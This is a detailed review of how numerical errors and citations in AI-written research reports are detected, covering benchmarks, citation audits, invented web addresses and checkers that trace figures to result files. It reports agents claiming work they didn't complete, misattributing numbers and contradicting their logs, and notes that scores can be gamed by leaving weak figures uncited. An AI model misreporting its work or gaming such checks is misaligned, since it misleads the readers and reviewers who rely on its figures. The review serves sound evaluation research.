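Zubeldia and colleagues tested Skepthical and other systems on papers with planted errors. They used language models to plant 45 numerical errors in copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 45 in copies of 15 machine-learning papers. One subtle error changed the upper limit of a ratio from 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body. In a clearer case, the original paper reported a 200-fold speedup from 13 hours to 4 minutes, and the altered copy said 6 minutes. Dividing 13 hours by 200 gives 3.9 minutes. One blatant error described a split into 40% and "the remaining 75%".

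Skepthical found 36 of the 45 planted errors in astrophysics and 41 of the 45 in machine learning, but its numerics module accounts for only part of this result. Of the 36 errors found in astrophysics, 27 appear in the module's own section of the review, or 60% of the 45 planted. The other nine appear only elsewhere in the review. GPT-5.5 may have noticed some of the 27 in its final reading, so the fixed arithmetic may have found fewer. The module missed the other planted errors because it never selected those statements for a check.

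The other systems show how much depends on the model and its instructions:

| System | Instructions | Found in astrophysics | Found in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | Its own modules | 80% | 91% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Skepthical's full instructions | 91% | 87% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 42% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 without tools | 471 words | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 without tools | One sentence | 80% | 80% |
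| Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools | One sentence | 13% | 4% |

Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found as large a share of the astrophysics errors as Skepthical did. With 471 words of instructions on what to look for, it did better than Skepthical in both fields. Claude Code, a coding agent, could run programs in both of its tests. It wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers when given the full instructions. With only the one-sentence request, it wrote none and found fewer than half as many errors.

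Skepthical's advantage over the 471-word prompt was that it raised fewer false alarms. On unaltered papers, 17% of GPT-5.5's objections in astrophysics and 21% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% and 4% of Skepthical's. These figures cover objections of every kind, and most of the extra false alarms in astrophysics concerned mathematics, so they don't show which system is more reliable at checking numbers alone. A Skepthical review cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes, while single-model reviews with the one-sentence prompt averaged $0.45 and about a minute.

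In astrophysics, the numerical errors found by Skepthical and the fully instructed Claude Code overlapped about as much as chance would predict. If their misses are independent, the two together would miss about 2% of the errors. Running two different checkers may therefore help more than improving one of them, though the user would also have to deal with the false alarms from both.

These rates may be a little high. A panel of language models decided whether each review had identified each error. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions, all on a single paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127, and in the other five the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected. The papers were also at most 20 pages long, and a checker has more statements to search through in a longer report.

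### False alarms in company accounts

Financial statements should be the easiest documents to check, because accounting rules tie so many of their figures together. For instance, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and net income must be the same in the income statement and the cash flow statement. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) took the statements of 43 large US companies and made 1,942 altered versions, most with one figure changed by 0.5% to 20%.

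A program with 15 accounting rules caught 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms on the 43 unaltered sets. False alarms were impossible there because Panda had prepared the data so that those 15 rules held exactly. The program caught every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of the errors in sums within a statement and 14% of those between one year and the next. At its strictest setting, it caught a change of 0.5% about as reliably as one of 20% if a rule covered the altered figure, and missed both if no rule did.

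When expanded to 30 rules, the program caught every error, but it also flagged every correct set of statements. Some of the new rules treated incomplete lists as complete. One compared a company's spending on buildings and equipment with its total cash flow from investing, which also includes acquisitions and sales of investments. Even in correct statements, the two figures could differ by more than 1,000%.

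Language models made a similar mistake. Panda reports 14 complete runs, each with a different model, on 105 sets of statements, 43 correct and 62 containing an error. In nine of the runs, the model flagged at least 95% of the correct sets, so its warnings were almost no evidence of an error. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it listed simplified sums to check, which could have led the models to assume that the visible items made up the whole of each total.

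One model found all 62 errors and flagged none of the correct sets, but formatting may have made some errors easier to spot. Some altered figures had decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the others, the same model found 79% of the errors, still without a false alarm. Because there were only 43 correct sets, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

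*Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) measured how often totals add up in real, untidied filings. US companies have to declare in machine-readable form which lines of a statement add up to which totals, so Martin's program didn't have to guess. It tested 104,408 declared totals in 2,826 annual reports from 200 randomly chosen companies, and 87.7% added up exactly. A program that flagged all the others would raise about 12,800 alarms, or between four and five per annual report.

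Few of those alarms would be caused by a faulty sum. The share of totals that added up rose to 89.8% after allowing for rounding and for lines that companies had broken down further. In most of the remaining cases, one of the declared parts had no number for that period. When every part had a number, 98.7% of totals added up. The regulator's filing system accepts reports whether or not their totals add up, so some official documents contain faulty sums, and an agent that copies one of those tables accurately will copy the inconsistency too.

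Companies also change what a line includes. Apple's annual report for 2021 lists "Other" under financing activities as −$126 million for 2020, while the next year's report lists it as +$754 million for 2020. Both figures are correct, because Apple had moved $880 million in proceeds from issuing shares into "Other" (880 − 126 = 754). If an agent drew on both reports, it could print both figures, and a program that matches repeated quantities would flag a contradiction. The flag would be useful because the reader needs to know that the definition changed. But if the agent then replaced one figure with the other, it could compare years that use different definitions.

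### Consistent but wrong

A wrong number passes all of these checks if the agent uses it consistently. Suppose the true number of homes with a battery is 1.2 million, and the agent misreads it as 1.5 million before it starts writing. The summary, the body and the chart will all have 1.5 million, so the program will flag nothing.

Mistakes about units are especially hard to detect by looking for contradictions. If an agent reads a table in thousands of dollars as if it were in millions, every figure from it becomes a thousand times too large, but the parts still add up to the totals, and percentages and growth rates stay the same. Sales that rose from $4.0 million to $5.0 million would be reported as rising from $4.0 billion to $5.0 billion, which is still a 25% increase. The program could detect the error only if the report gave one of the amounts correctly elsewhere.

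A system's reports can score well for consistency but poorly for accuracy. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave nine deep-research systems, built mostly on models from late 2025, 100 tasks that called for reports with charts and images. GPT-5.2 scored each report out of 100 based on how many factual and logical contradictions it found in the text. The systems' averages ranged from 76 to 92. GPT-5.2 also compared each chart with the sources the report cited for it, and on this check the averages ranged from about 6 to 79 among the eight systems that produced visuals.

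| System | Consistency within the report | Consistency of charts with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.6 | 92.4 | 56.0 |
| Grok 4.1 DeepSearch | 89.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search | 84.0 | 67.5 |
| TVIR-Agent with Qwen3-Max | 83.0 | 78.6 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 80.9 | 8.4 |
| TVIR-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.2 | 77.6 |

Grok had the second-highest score for consistency within the report and the lowest for its charts. The system with the lowest consistency score, a version of Ma and colleagues' own agent, had one of the best chart scores. A report with more data from more sources may have more figures that can conflict. A buyer who chose among these systems by consistency alone could have picked one whose charts barely matched their sources. The scores depend on a language model's count of problems, so a score of 92 doesn't mean that 92% of the numbers agree.

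An automatic repair can remove the only visible sign of an error. If the agent settles (c) by changing the body's 1.5 million to the summary's 1.2 million, the report becomes consistent. But if 1.5 million was correct, the reader has lost both the right figure and the warning. The agent should keep a record of the conflict until it has checked both figures against their sources.

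## Does the cited source really contain the number?

A checker has to open the source to catch an error that is consistent throughout a report. A citation audit checks whether each cited source exists and supports the sentence that cites it. For a number, the auditor can check, in order from easiest to hardest, whether the source exists, whether it opens, whether it contains the number, whether the number means the same thing in the source as in the report, and whether the source itself is right.

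In the home-battery passage, error (d) was a 12% fall in battery prices, attributed to a survey of installers. Error (e) was a fund's return of exactly 30.2% a year, which had no citation, so an audit that starts from the citations would miss it. The last column of the table covers the case where the agent had linked that figure to the fund's home page.

| Test | (d) 12% fall in battery prices | (e) 30.2% a year, with a link added |
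|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Pass | Pass |
| The checker can open it | Pass | Pass |
| It contains the number | Pass | Fail |
| The number means the same thing there | Fail: it is the fall in installation costs | Not reached |
| The source is right | Not reached | Not reached |

Neither failure proves that the number is false, only that the reader has no reason yet to believe it.

The benchmark *LiveResearchBench* (2025) scores citation association (whether factual claims have citations at all) separately from citation accuracy (whether the cited sources support them). Without the added link, (e) fails on association. An auditor who scored only accuracy would miss this failure, and an agent could raise its accuracy score by leaving its weakest figures uncited.

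### Web addresses that never existed

A program can check whether a source exists without understanding the text. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 web addresses that ten AI systems had cited in answers to 100 research questions. Their program requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they counted the address as stale, meaning a real page that had gone offline. Otherwise, they counted it as invented.

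| System | Addresses per question | Dead | Of all addresses, apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 4 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Across the ten systems, 5% to 18% of the addresses were dead and 3% to 13% were apparently invented. At these rates, a report from Google's agent contained about 15 invented addresses, and a report from OpenAI's agent contained one or two. All the systems date from 2025 or earlier.

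Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research agents invent web addresses more often than models that do a simple search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. But nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Google's agent, and OpenAI's had a lower rate than most of the simpler systems. A more useful comparison is between the two systems that use Gemini 2.5 Pro. The research agent's rate was almost three times the other's, so the cause probably lies in how the agent handles its sources rather than in the model. The researchers suspect that it blends parts of several real addresses into a plausible new one. Nomad, the G42 system, avoids much of this risk because its models pass along a short key and never write out a full address, which the software looks up at the end.

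Gaps in the archive push up the researchers' rates of invented links, so the rates may not be lower bounds, as the researchers call them. The program counted a real page as invented if the page went offline before the archive copied it. One wrong character in a real address could have the same effect, even though the agent may well have read the page and copied the number correctly.

A stale address is less serious because a checker can often look for the number in an archived copy. For GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models with search, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy, which suggests that the models didn't take those addresses from search results.

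Some pages exist but block automated programs. In a larger test with 168,021 addresses and three models from 2025, 7% to 17% of each model's addresses returned a refusal code that many websites send to automated visitors. Most of these pages belonged to academic publishers such as ScienceDirect. When the researchers tried refused addresses in a real browser, 99.7% were live. An audit that counted every refusal as a bad citation would penalise agents for citing journals.

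Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests an address and reports whether the page is live, stale or probably invented. The share of dead addresses in their final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. Even when the tool works, it shows only that a page is live, so a model could replace a dead link with a working page on the same subject that doesn't contain the number.

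### Matching the digits

The next test, value matching, checks only whether the number appears somewhere in the source. A program can do this without a language model, and can run the same search on an agent's own result files. The most detailed version for cited reports is the "numeric grounding" score that Jia and colleagues devised for Nomad.

The program first divides each section into units, each of which is a sentence, a list item or a table row. From each unit it extracts every string of digits, along with any minus sign, currency symbol, comma, decimal point, percent sign or suffix such as "K" or "million". It uses separate rules to find years. It then converts the numbers to a standard form, so that "$1.5M" becomes 1500000, and does the same for the numbers in every source the report cites.

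For each number, the program searches the sources cited in the same unit, then those cited elsewhere in the section, then those cited anywhere in the report. If none of them contains the number, it searches the report's earlier sections and finally the agent's working notes. The program tags the number according to where it was found, and each tag has a weight.

| Where the program finds the number | Tag | Weight |
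|---|---|---|
| A source cited in the same unit | `ref` | 1.0 |
| A source cited elsewhere in the section; the unit has no citation | `sec_ref` | 0.8 |
| A source cited elsewhere in the report; the unit has no citation | `report_ref` | 0.7 |
| No cited source, but an earlier section | `prev_section` | 0.5 |
| Only the agent's working notes | `explorer` | 0.5 |
| A source cited elsewhere in the section; the unit cites a different one | `misattributed_section` | 0.4 |
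| A source cited elsewhere in the report; the unit cites a different one | `misattributed_report` | 0.2 |
| Nowhere, and the cited source wouldn't open | `unverified` | 0.1 |
| Nowhere, though the cited sources are readable | `incorrect_ref` | 0 |
| Nowhere, and there is no citation | `no_ref` | 0 |

A section's score is the average weight of its numbers. Here is an invented section with five numbers:

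| Number | What the program finds | Tag | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of $5.0 billion | The market study cited in the sentence contains it | `ref` | 1 |
| 12% fall in battery prices | The installers' survey cited in the sentence contains it | `ref` | 1 |
| 1.5 million homes | Only a different source in the section contains it | `misattributed_section` | 0.4 |
| 45% market share | No source contains it, but an earlier section does | `prev_section` | 0.5 |
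| Return of 30.2% a year | The cited page doesn't contain it, and nor does anything else | `incorrect_ref` | 0 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.58, or 58 on the 0-to-100 scale the researchers use in their results. The report's score is the average of its section scores, weighted by how many numbers each section contains.

The 12% gets a full score, although it is error (d). Jia and colleagues give a similar example, in which a report says that revenue grew by 15%, but the 15% in the cited source is growth in users. Their program would accept the number, so they also have a language model judge whether the source supports the whole claim.

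The lower weights for distant sources make sense, because a program that searches more text finds more matches by accident. Suppose a report cites 20 sources and each contains a random tenth of the whole-number percentages from 1% to 99%. An invented percentage would appear in the source cited beside it 10% of the time, but in at least one of the 20 sources 88% of the time. A match somewhere in the report's sources is therefore very weak evidence for a small round number, though it would be much stronger evidence for a figure like 2,854,645 shares.

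The half marks for repetition are harder to justify. If an agent invents a figure in one section and repeats it in four later ones, it scores 0 once and 0.5 four times, for an average of 0.4. The researchers wanted to avoid penalising a report for repeating a number without its citation, but the rule also gives credit for repeating an unsupported number.

### Why the same reports got two different scores

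Jia and colleagues compared Nomad with OpenAI's o3-deep-research and an open-source agent called GPT Researcher. The systems wrote reports on two topics, global health and AI agents, either with a supplied collection of documents or with only the web. The comparison used 35 reports per system in each of these four settings. The table gives the range across the settings.

| System | Share of numbers grounded | Weighted score for numbers | Score for claim support, from a language model |
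|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 22–33% | 65–78 | 73–82 |
| GPT Researcher | 11–21% | 34–45 | 28–48 |
| Nomad | 76–84% | 60–68 | 46–68 |

Nomad is far ahead on the share of numbers that are grounded. But o3-deep-research beats it on the weighted score in three of the four settings, and on the language model's verdicts in all four.

According to the paper, the weighted score depends on where the program found each number. That can account for Nomad's figures. If 80% of its numbers are grounded with an average weight of 0.8, the score is 64. But it can't account for the figures of o3-deep-research. A number that the program can't find gets a weight of no more than 0.1, so if a third of the numbers had full weight and the program found none of the others, the score could be at most about 40.

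A more likely explanation is that the share is calculated from all the numbers pooled together, while the score is averaged across reports. Suppose nine reports have 20 numbers each, 15 of them grounded, and a tenth report has 400 numbers, only 20 of them grounded. The pooled share is 155 out of 580, or 27%, but the average of the ten reports' rates is 68%. A few long reports full of unmatched numbers could produce such a gap. The count of grounded numbers may also leave out some that earn partial credit in the score.

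There are other reasons for some caution about Nomad's advantage in the first column. Its makers devised the test, and Nomad stores the text of its sources in a database that suits this kind of search. For another system, the checker may have to fetch a page from the web, and if the page doesn't open, the numbers cited to it count as ungrounded. Nomad also has a verifier that rejects weak findings before the writing starts, and the comparison included only Nomad reports whose findings had passed.

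A number that is "not grounded" may still be correct. A language model gave the claims from o3-deep-research the highest scores for support, which would be unlikely if 70% or more of its numbers were false. An exact search misses a correct number if the report rounds $4.97 billion to $5.0 billion, if the source is a table in thousands that prints 1.2 million as "1,200", or if the agent calculated the number itself. Some numbers in a report, such as the 3 in "3 options for investors", aren't claims about the world.

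The language model scores a claim 1 if a cited source fully supports it, 0.5 if the support is partial, 0 if there is none, and 0.3 if the claim has no citation. An agent that invents a figure would therefore score higher by citing nothing than by citing a source that doesn't support the figure.

### Almost the right number

A language model that checks a claim against its source can miss small differences. If the source gives a profit margin of 12.4% and the report gives 12.7%, the two sentences look almost identical. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured this weakness in a system that checks AI-written answers about company filings.

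FinGround splits an answer into single claims and sorts them into six types, each checked in its own way. For a stated figure, it extracts the value, unit, period and company, then compares them with cells in the source's tables. It can catch a number attached to the wrong year, which comparing the value alone would miss. For a calculated figure such as a profit margin, it picks one of 47 formulas, finds the inputs and redoes the calculation, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding.

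On the main test set, FinGround caught 90.2% of the wrong claims. On 50 claims with values within 5% of the truth, it caught 71.4%. No whole number of claims out of 50 gives that percentage, so it may be an average over several runs. Most of the errors it missed were differences of no more than 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% for amounts of money.

Guo and colleagues then tried numerical thresholds, which flag a figure if it differs from the source by more than a set amount. These caught 89% of the near misses, but also raised the false-positive rate by 8.3 percentage points, from about 6%. At these rates, in a report with 150 figures, four of them slightly wrong, the thresholds would on average catch 0.7 more errors and wrongly flag about 12 more correct figures. FinGround's tests used short answers to questions about filings, so the rates may differ for long reports.

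Rounding makes it hard to choose how much difference to allow between the report's number and the source's. If the source gives $4.97 billion, "$5.0 billion" is a fair way to write it, but "$5.1 billion" is wrong. A program that accepts any difference up to 5% passes both, and one that requires an exact match flags both. A better program would round the source's figure to the precision used in the report. Here that gives $5.0 billion, so the program would flag only "$5.1 billion".

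Later revisions to company figures, such as Apple's to its 2020 accounts, caused 31% of the false alarms. Another 52% involved cautious language such as "may" or "could potentially".

More exact citations would make all these comparisons easier. In a four-week trial at one financial firm, 24 analysts used a version of FinGround that cited the table, row and column for a figure. They strongly preferred this to citations of whole paragraphs, and could check a figure in seconds rather than minutes.

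### Does the page support the sentence?

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automated the reading that can catch a misattributed number such as (d), using a procedure called FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness). The benchmark has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Rao and colleagues took the ten systems' answers from it.

FACT uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to list the statements in a report together with the web address cited for each. If several statements with the same address give the same fact, the model keeps only one. A program then downloads the text of each page, and the model labels each statement "support" or "not support" depending on whether the page contains enough evidence for it.

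These verdicts give each agent's citation accuracy (the share of statements that the cited page supports) and its average number of supported citations per report. The table shows both for four agents as they were in the first half of 2025. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Agent | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
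| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31 | about 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8 | about 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111 | about 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 41 | about 12 |

Gemini's reports contained the most supported statements and also the most unsupported ones. A reader who wants broad coverage might prefer them, but would have to find about eight times as many bad citations as in a Perplexity report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had only a search tool, was more accurate than all four agents, at 93.7%, and had 32 supported citations per report.

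A summary of the 2026 conference version of *DeepResearch Bench* gives somewhat lower figures for three of the agents: 82.6% for Perplexity, 78.3% for Gemini and 75.0% for OpenAI. It also includes an open-source agent from the company LangChain, running GPT-5. That agent scored higher than the Gemini and OpenAI agents on overall report quality, but its citation accuracy was only 32.9%.

These scores cover every kind of statement. Haque and colleagues found that sources supported numerical claims less often than descriptive ones, so the rates for numbers alone may be lower. Their test, which used investment reports, also ranked the agents differently. OpenAI's agent came first in that test but last of the four here, and Grok's scored 84% here but between 50% and 62% in theirs. The tasks and the judging models were different, and the companies may have changed their agents between the tests.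 Neither ranking is a reliable guide for a buyer who needs a different kind of report.

Limiting the model to two verdicts also affects the result. If a sentence gives both the size of a market and its growth rate, and the cited page contains only the size, the model has to accept or reject the whole sentence. In *OpenBioRQ*, the rate of bad citations roughly doubled when partial support counted as a failure. An audit of numbers would be more precise if it checked each figure as a separate claim.

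FACT should reject (d), but only if the model identifies what the survey's 12% refers to. Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people to compare reports, but the comparison in the paper's main text tests their separate score for report quality, not how often FACT wrongly accepts a citation.

### When the source is wrong

A perfect citation audit would still pass a false number if the agent had copied it accurately from a source that was wrong. Guo and colleagues warn that "supported" in their system means consistent with the source, not that the source is correct. Martin found that even official company filings can contain incorrect sums.

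*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for comparing research reports. It includes an LLM verifier that checks claims likely to affect the comparison and gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. The verifier may use only the report's cited sources for the first verdict, but may also use pages from a further search for the second. Its instructions say that a good page from that search must not make up for a bad citation.

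The two verdicts can combine in four ways, shown here for the claim that battery prices fell by 12%.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | The survey gives a 12% fall in battery prices, and prices did fall by 12% | The survey gives a 12% fall, but its authors miscalculated |
| **The source doesn't support it** | The survey's 12% is about installation costs, but battery prices happened to fall by 12% too | The survey's 12% is about installation costs, and battery prices fell by 5% |

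The right correction depends on both whether the number is true and whether the cited source supports it. A correct number with a bad citation needs a better source, but if the source supports a number that is false, the number itself has to be replaced. If an audit reports only whether the source supports the number, an editor might delete a correct figure or keep a false one.

The verifier can also label a claim as partly supported by the source, contradicted by it, or impossible to decide from the material it provides. Under the verifier's instructions, neither a page that won't open nor a study done under different conditions counts as a contradiction.

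One of the benchmark's examples closely resembles (d). A report by Google's Gemini agent compared ways of removing alcohol from wine. According to the report, a machine called a spinning cone column works in two stages, at 26–32 °C and 35–45 °C, and recovers all of the aroma. The study it cited was about a different technology, GoLo, which has no moving parts and runs under different conditions. The citation therefore doesn't support the temperatures, but they may still be right for a spinning cone column. A checker would need a source about that machine to find out.

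In this case, the finding lowered the report's score for evidence from 4 to 3 out of 5. Across the benchmark, such findings made little difference to which report scored higher. The system agreed with a human reviewer's overall preference on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, whether or not Wu and colleagues included the verifier's findings in the scoring. A report can win a comparison on its coverage and analysis and still contain a wrong figure that matters a great deal to someone who uses it.

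The verifier also made mistakes. In the wine example, it summarised the evidence on aroma recovery incompletely. The researchers also found cases in which it mixed up publication years. In other cases, a report lost marks because a source wouldn't open, despite the instruction not to treat a missing page as evidence against a claim.

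## Can a number the agent calculated be traced to the calculation?

When an agent calculates a number itself, the evidence is in its result files instead of a cited source. Establishing the number's provenance, the record of which source or calculation produced it, can be difficult because an agent may run one program many times with different settings, leaving thousands of numbers, many of them nearly identical.

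### The files behind 135 papers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied this question in *Into the Unknown*, for which nine agents wrote 135 papers on 15 research problems. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed the problems as unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The agents received the original papers with their code and data. The rules required every number in an agent's paper to match an entry in that agent's logs.

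The judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 papers on integrity. Of the 114 that failed, 90 didn't match their own code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

The organisers published each agent's working folder, including its code, logs and result files, so outsiders can look for where any number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues first examined the judge's verdicts on individual criteria. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers were traceable. One paper claimed 400 training epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs show 320. Another claimed ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine.

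### Real numbers in the wrong place

The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They set aside 45 that weren't results, such as settings the agent had chosen. They judged 158 of the other 211 traceable, meaning that a result file gave that value for the quantity described in the paper. The remaining 53 were unsupported. Of these, 47 were misattributed and six were not found. A misattributed number was in the files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run.

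In the sample, 89% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. The researchers had deliberately included extra numbers that their automatic checker had approved, and after they weighted the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, the share was 81%. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 45, though only after the first had corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

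Agents repeatedly misreported a standard deviation, which measures how much results vary, as a mean. For example, one agent gave its method's error as 0.045, but the 0.0453 in the files was a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another mistake was to credit the new method with a result from the baseline, the run used for comparison. One agent claimed that its method achieved a fidelity (how closely a quantum state matches the intended one) of 0.9992, but the baseline had produced that figure.

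A match in the files can also be a coincidence. One paper reported that a method increased the number of operations by a factor of 1.57, but the match was a log line for a step that took 1.57 seconds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say only a few of the 47 matched unrelated lines like this. But when they changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. At that rate, about 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers would have had a match even if the agents had invented all of them.

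This comparison may exaggerate the role of chance. The altered values were close to real results, and the files contain many similar numbers, so a wholly invented number might match less often. The annotators also rejected some coincidental matches, since at least three of the six numbers they labelled "not found" did have a match. Still, the 81% doesn't prove that agents rarely invent numbers. The best evidence of misattribution is cases like the fidelity of 0.9992, where the matching entry measures the same thing for a different run.

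### Why finding the digits isn't enough

Value matching, run on the agents' files, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. This is expected, because a misattributed number is by definition in the files. Of the numbers it accepted, 76% were traceable, compared with 75% of all the numbers checked.

Nomad's grounding score has the same weakness with web pages, and some systems that run experiments rely on a similar test. In *OmniScientist*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that turned raw data into a finished paper in all 36 of their test cases. Its software rejects an experiment's results if any reported number is missing from the output of the agent's code. They write that such checks "mathematically guarantee the strict traceability of every reported empirical claim". But this rule guarantees only that the digits appeared somewhere in the output,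 so it would accept the baseline's 0.9992. A later step does compare the paper's claims with the recorded analyses.

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system with a similar filter for tables of results, which blanks out any cell that isn't within 1% of a measured value. This should remove many invented entries, but a real value in the wrong row would stay. The 1% tolerance is also too loose for some quantities. If the files contain a fidelity of 0.9992, the filter would keep an entry of 0.9950, although researchers may be comparing methods that differ in the third decimal place.

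### Comparing the words around the number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around the same number in the files. It uses no language model and always gives the same result for the same files.

The program first extracts every number in the paper that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It skips whole numbers because most are counts, years or labels. For each number in the text, it collects the words in the surrounding 160 characters, and for each number in a table, it collects the row label, column heading and caption.

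It then lists the numbers in the agent's result files, with their labels and file names. It ignores the agent's notes, code and drafts, because a number can appear there without coming from an experiment.

An entry matches if it rounds to the number in the paper at the precision given there. For example, 0.87487 matches 0.8749, and 0.0804 matches 8.04%. The program discards matches in bulk data, such as long lists of raw measurements, because summary results rarely come from such data.

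Each remaining match gets a score for how many words it shares with the passage in the paper:

score = S / √(A × P)

Here P is the number of different words in the passage, A is the number of different words in the passage and the file entry combined, and S is the number that appear in both. Common words such as "the" don't count. Suppose the passage has nine words and the entry has seven, and they share three. Then A is 13, and the score is 3 / √(13 × 9), or 0.28. If they shared only one word, the score would be 0.09. A log line of 40 words that shared three with the passage would score 0.15, because the formula penalises long entries that share words with almost any passage. The program takes the highest score among the matches and requires at least 0.12.

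A number might still reach a score of 0.12 by luck in a file full of similar results, so the program repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the reported one. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.8749. If a decoy scores as high as the reported number, the words around the number don't identify a single result.

The program gives one of three verdicts. It certifies a number that scores at least 0.12 and higher than all its decoys. It labels a number "untraced" if it has no match outside the bulk data, and "unattributed" if it has such a match but scores below 0.12 or a decoy scores as high.

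Two numbers from the papers show how the checker differs from value matching, which accepts both. One paper reports a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits. Two entries match, and the better one is labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a value of 0.87487. It scores 0.38, no decoy scores as high, and the checker certifies the number. In another paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its models. The best of 24 matching entries is a configuration setting that scores 0.11, so the checker leaves the number unattributed. The annotators judged the first number traceable and the second misattributed, so the checker was right both times, though only narrowly the second time.

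A sentence can share words with a calculation's label but mean something different. Suppose an agent had analysed the installers' survey itself and saved the 12% fall in installation costs as "battery installation cost change" in a file called "survey". The report's sentence about battery prices, error (d) in the home-battery passage, also contains "battery" and "survey", so it would score about 0.24. If no decoy scored as high, the checker would certify the error.

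Alfaqeeh and colleagues also measured what each part of the checker contributes. Requiring a score of 0.12 raised precision, here the share of accepted numbers that were traceable, from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoy test left precision at 92% and reduced the share of the sample's traceable numbers that the checker found from 60% to 49%. But it also cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 19% to 1.3%. The decoy test is therefore worth keeping for a user worried about invented numbers, though one worried mainly about misattributed numbers might do better without it.

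### The checker against a language model

The full checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and 78 of those 85 were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Its recall was much lower, as it certified only 34% to 39% of the traceable numbers after weighting. The 49% above is higher because the sample contained extra certified numbers.

The researchers compared the checker with an LLM verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, which received the annotators' written guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching file entries. The verifier accepted 95% of the traceable numbers. It also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all 19 of which were misattributed, while the checker accepted seven.

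For a fairer comparison, the researchers used the 129 numbers that had played no part in tuning any of the methods. Their published totals imply this breakdown:

| | LLM verifier accepts | LLM verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker certifies** | 52 numbers, 51 traceable | 5 numbers, none traceable |
| **Checker doesn't certify** | 50 numbers, 40 traceable | 22 numbers, 3 traceable |

Both methods had 89% precision on these numbers. The LLM verifier accepted nearly twice as many, so it found far more of the traceable ones but also accepted more errors, 11 compared with six.

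Using both methods makes it easier to decide which numbers a person should check. Numbers that both methods accepted were almost always traceable. Of the numbers that only the LLM verifier accepted, one in five was unsupported, so these need a human check. The LLM verifier's rejections were usually correct, whether or not the checker accepted the number.

Some of these groups are very small. The sample also contained extra certified numbers, so the share of numbers that both methods accept would be lower in an ordinary paper. The methods aren't fully independent either, because the LLM verifier received only entries that the checker's search had found and could not use the right entry if the search missed it.

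### "Not certified" doesn't mean "false"

Annotators could trace most of the numbers that the checker didn't certify. In the final sample, which the researchers drew after fixing the checker's rules, the annotators could trace 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers, or 57% after weighting. In the earlier sample, the weighted share was 72%.

Suppose a paper contains 100 such numbers and the checker performs as it did in the final sample. It would certify about 23, of which about 22 would be traceable. Of the other 77, about 44 would also be traceable and 33 (43%) would not, so an editor who deleted all 77 would remove more traceable numbers than untraceable ones.

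Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but the score was slightly too low, usually because the sentence contained several results. Longer passages get lower scores, so the three shared words that gave 0.28 with a nine-word passage would give only 0.11 with a 25-word one. In another six cases, decoys matched equally well because the files contained dense grids of similar results. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher than the right one.

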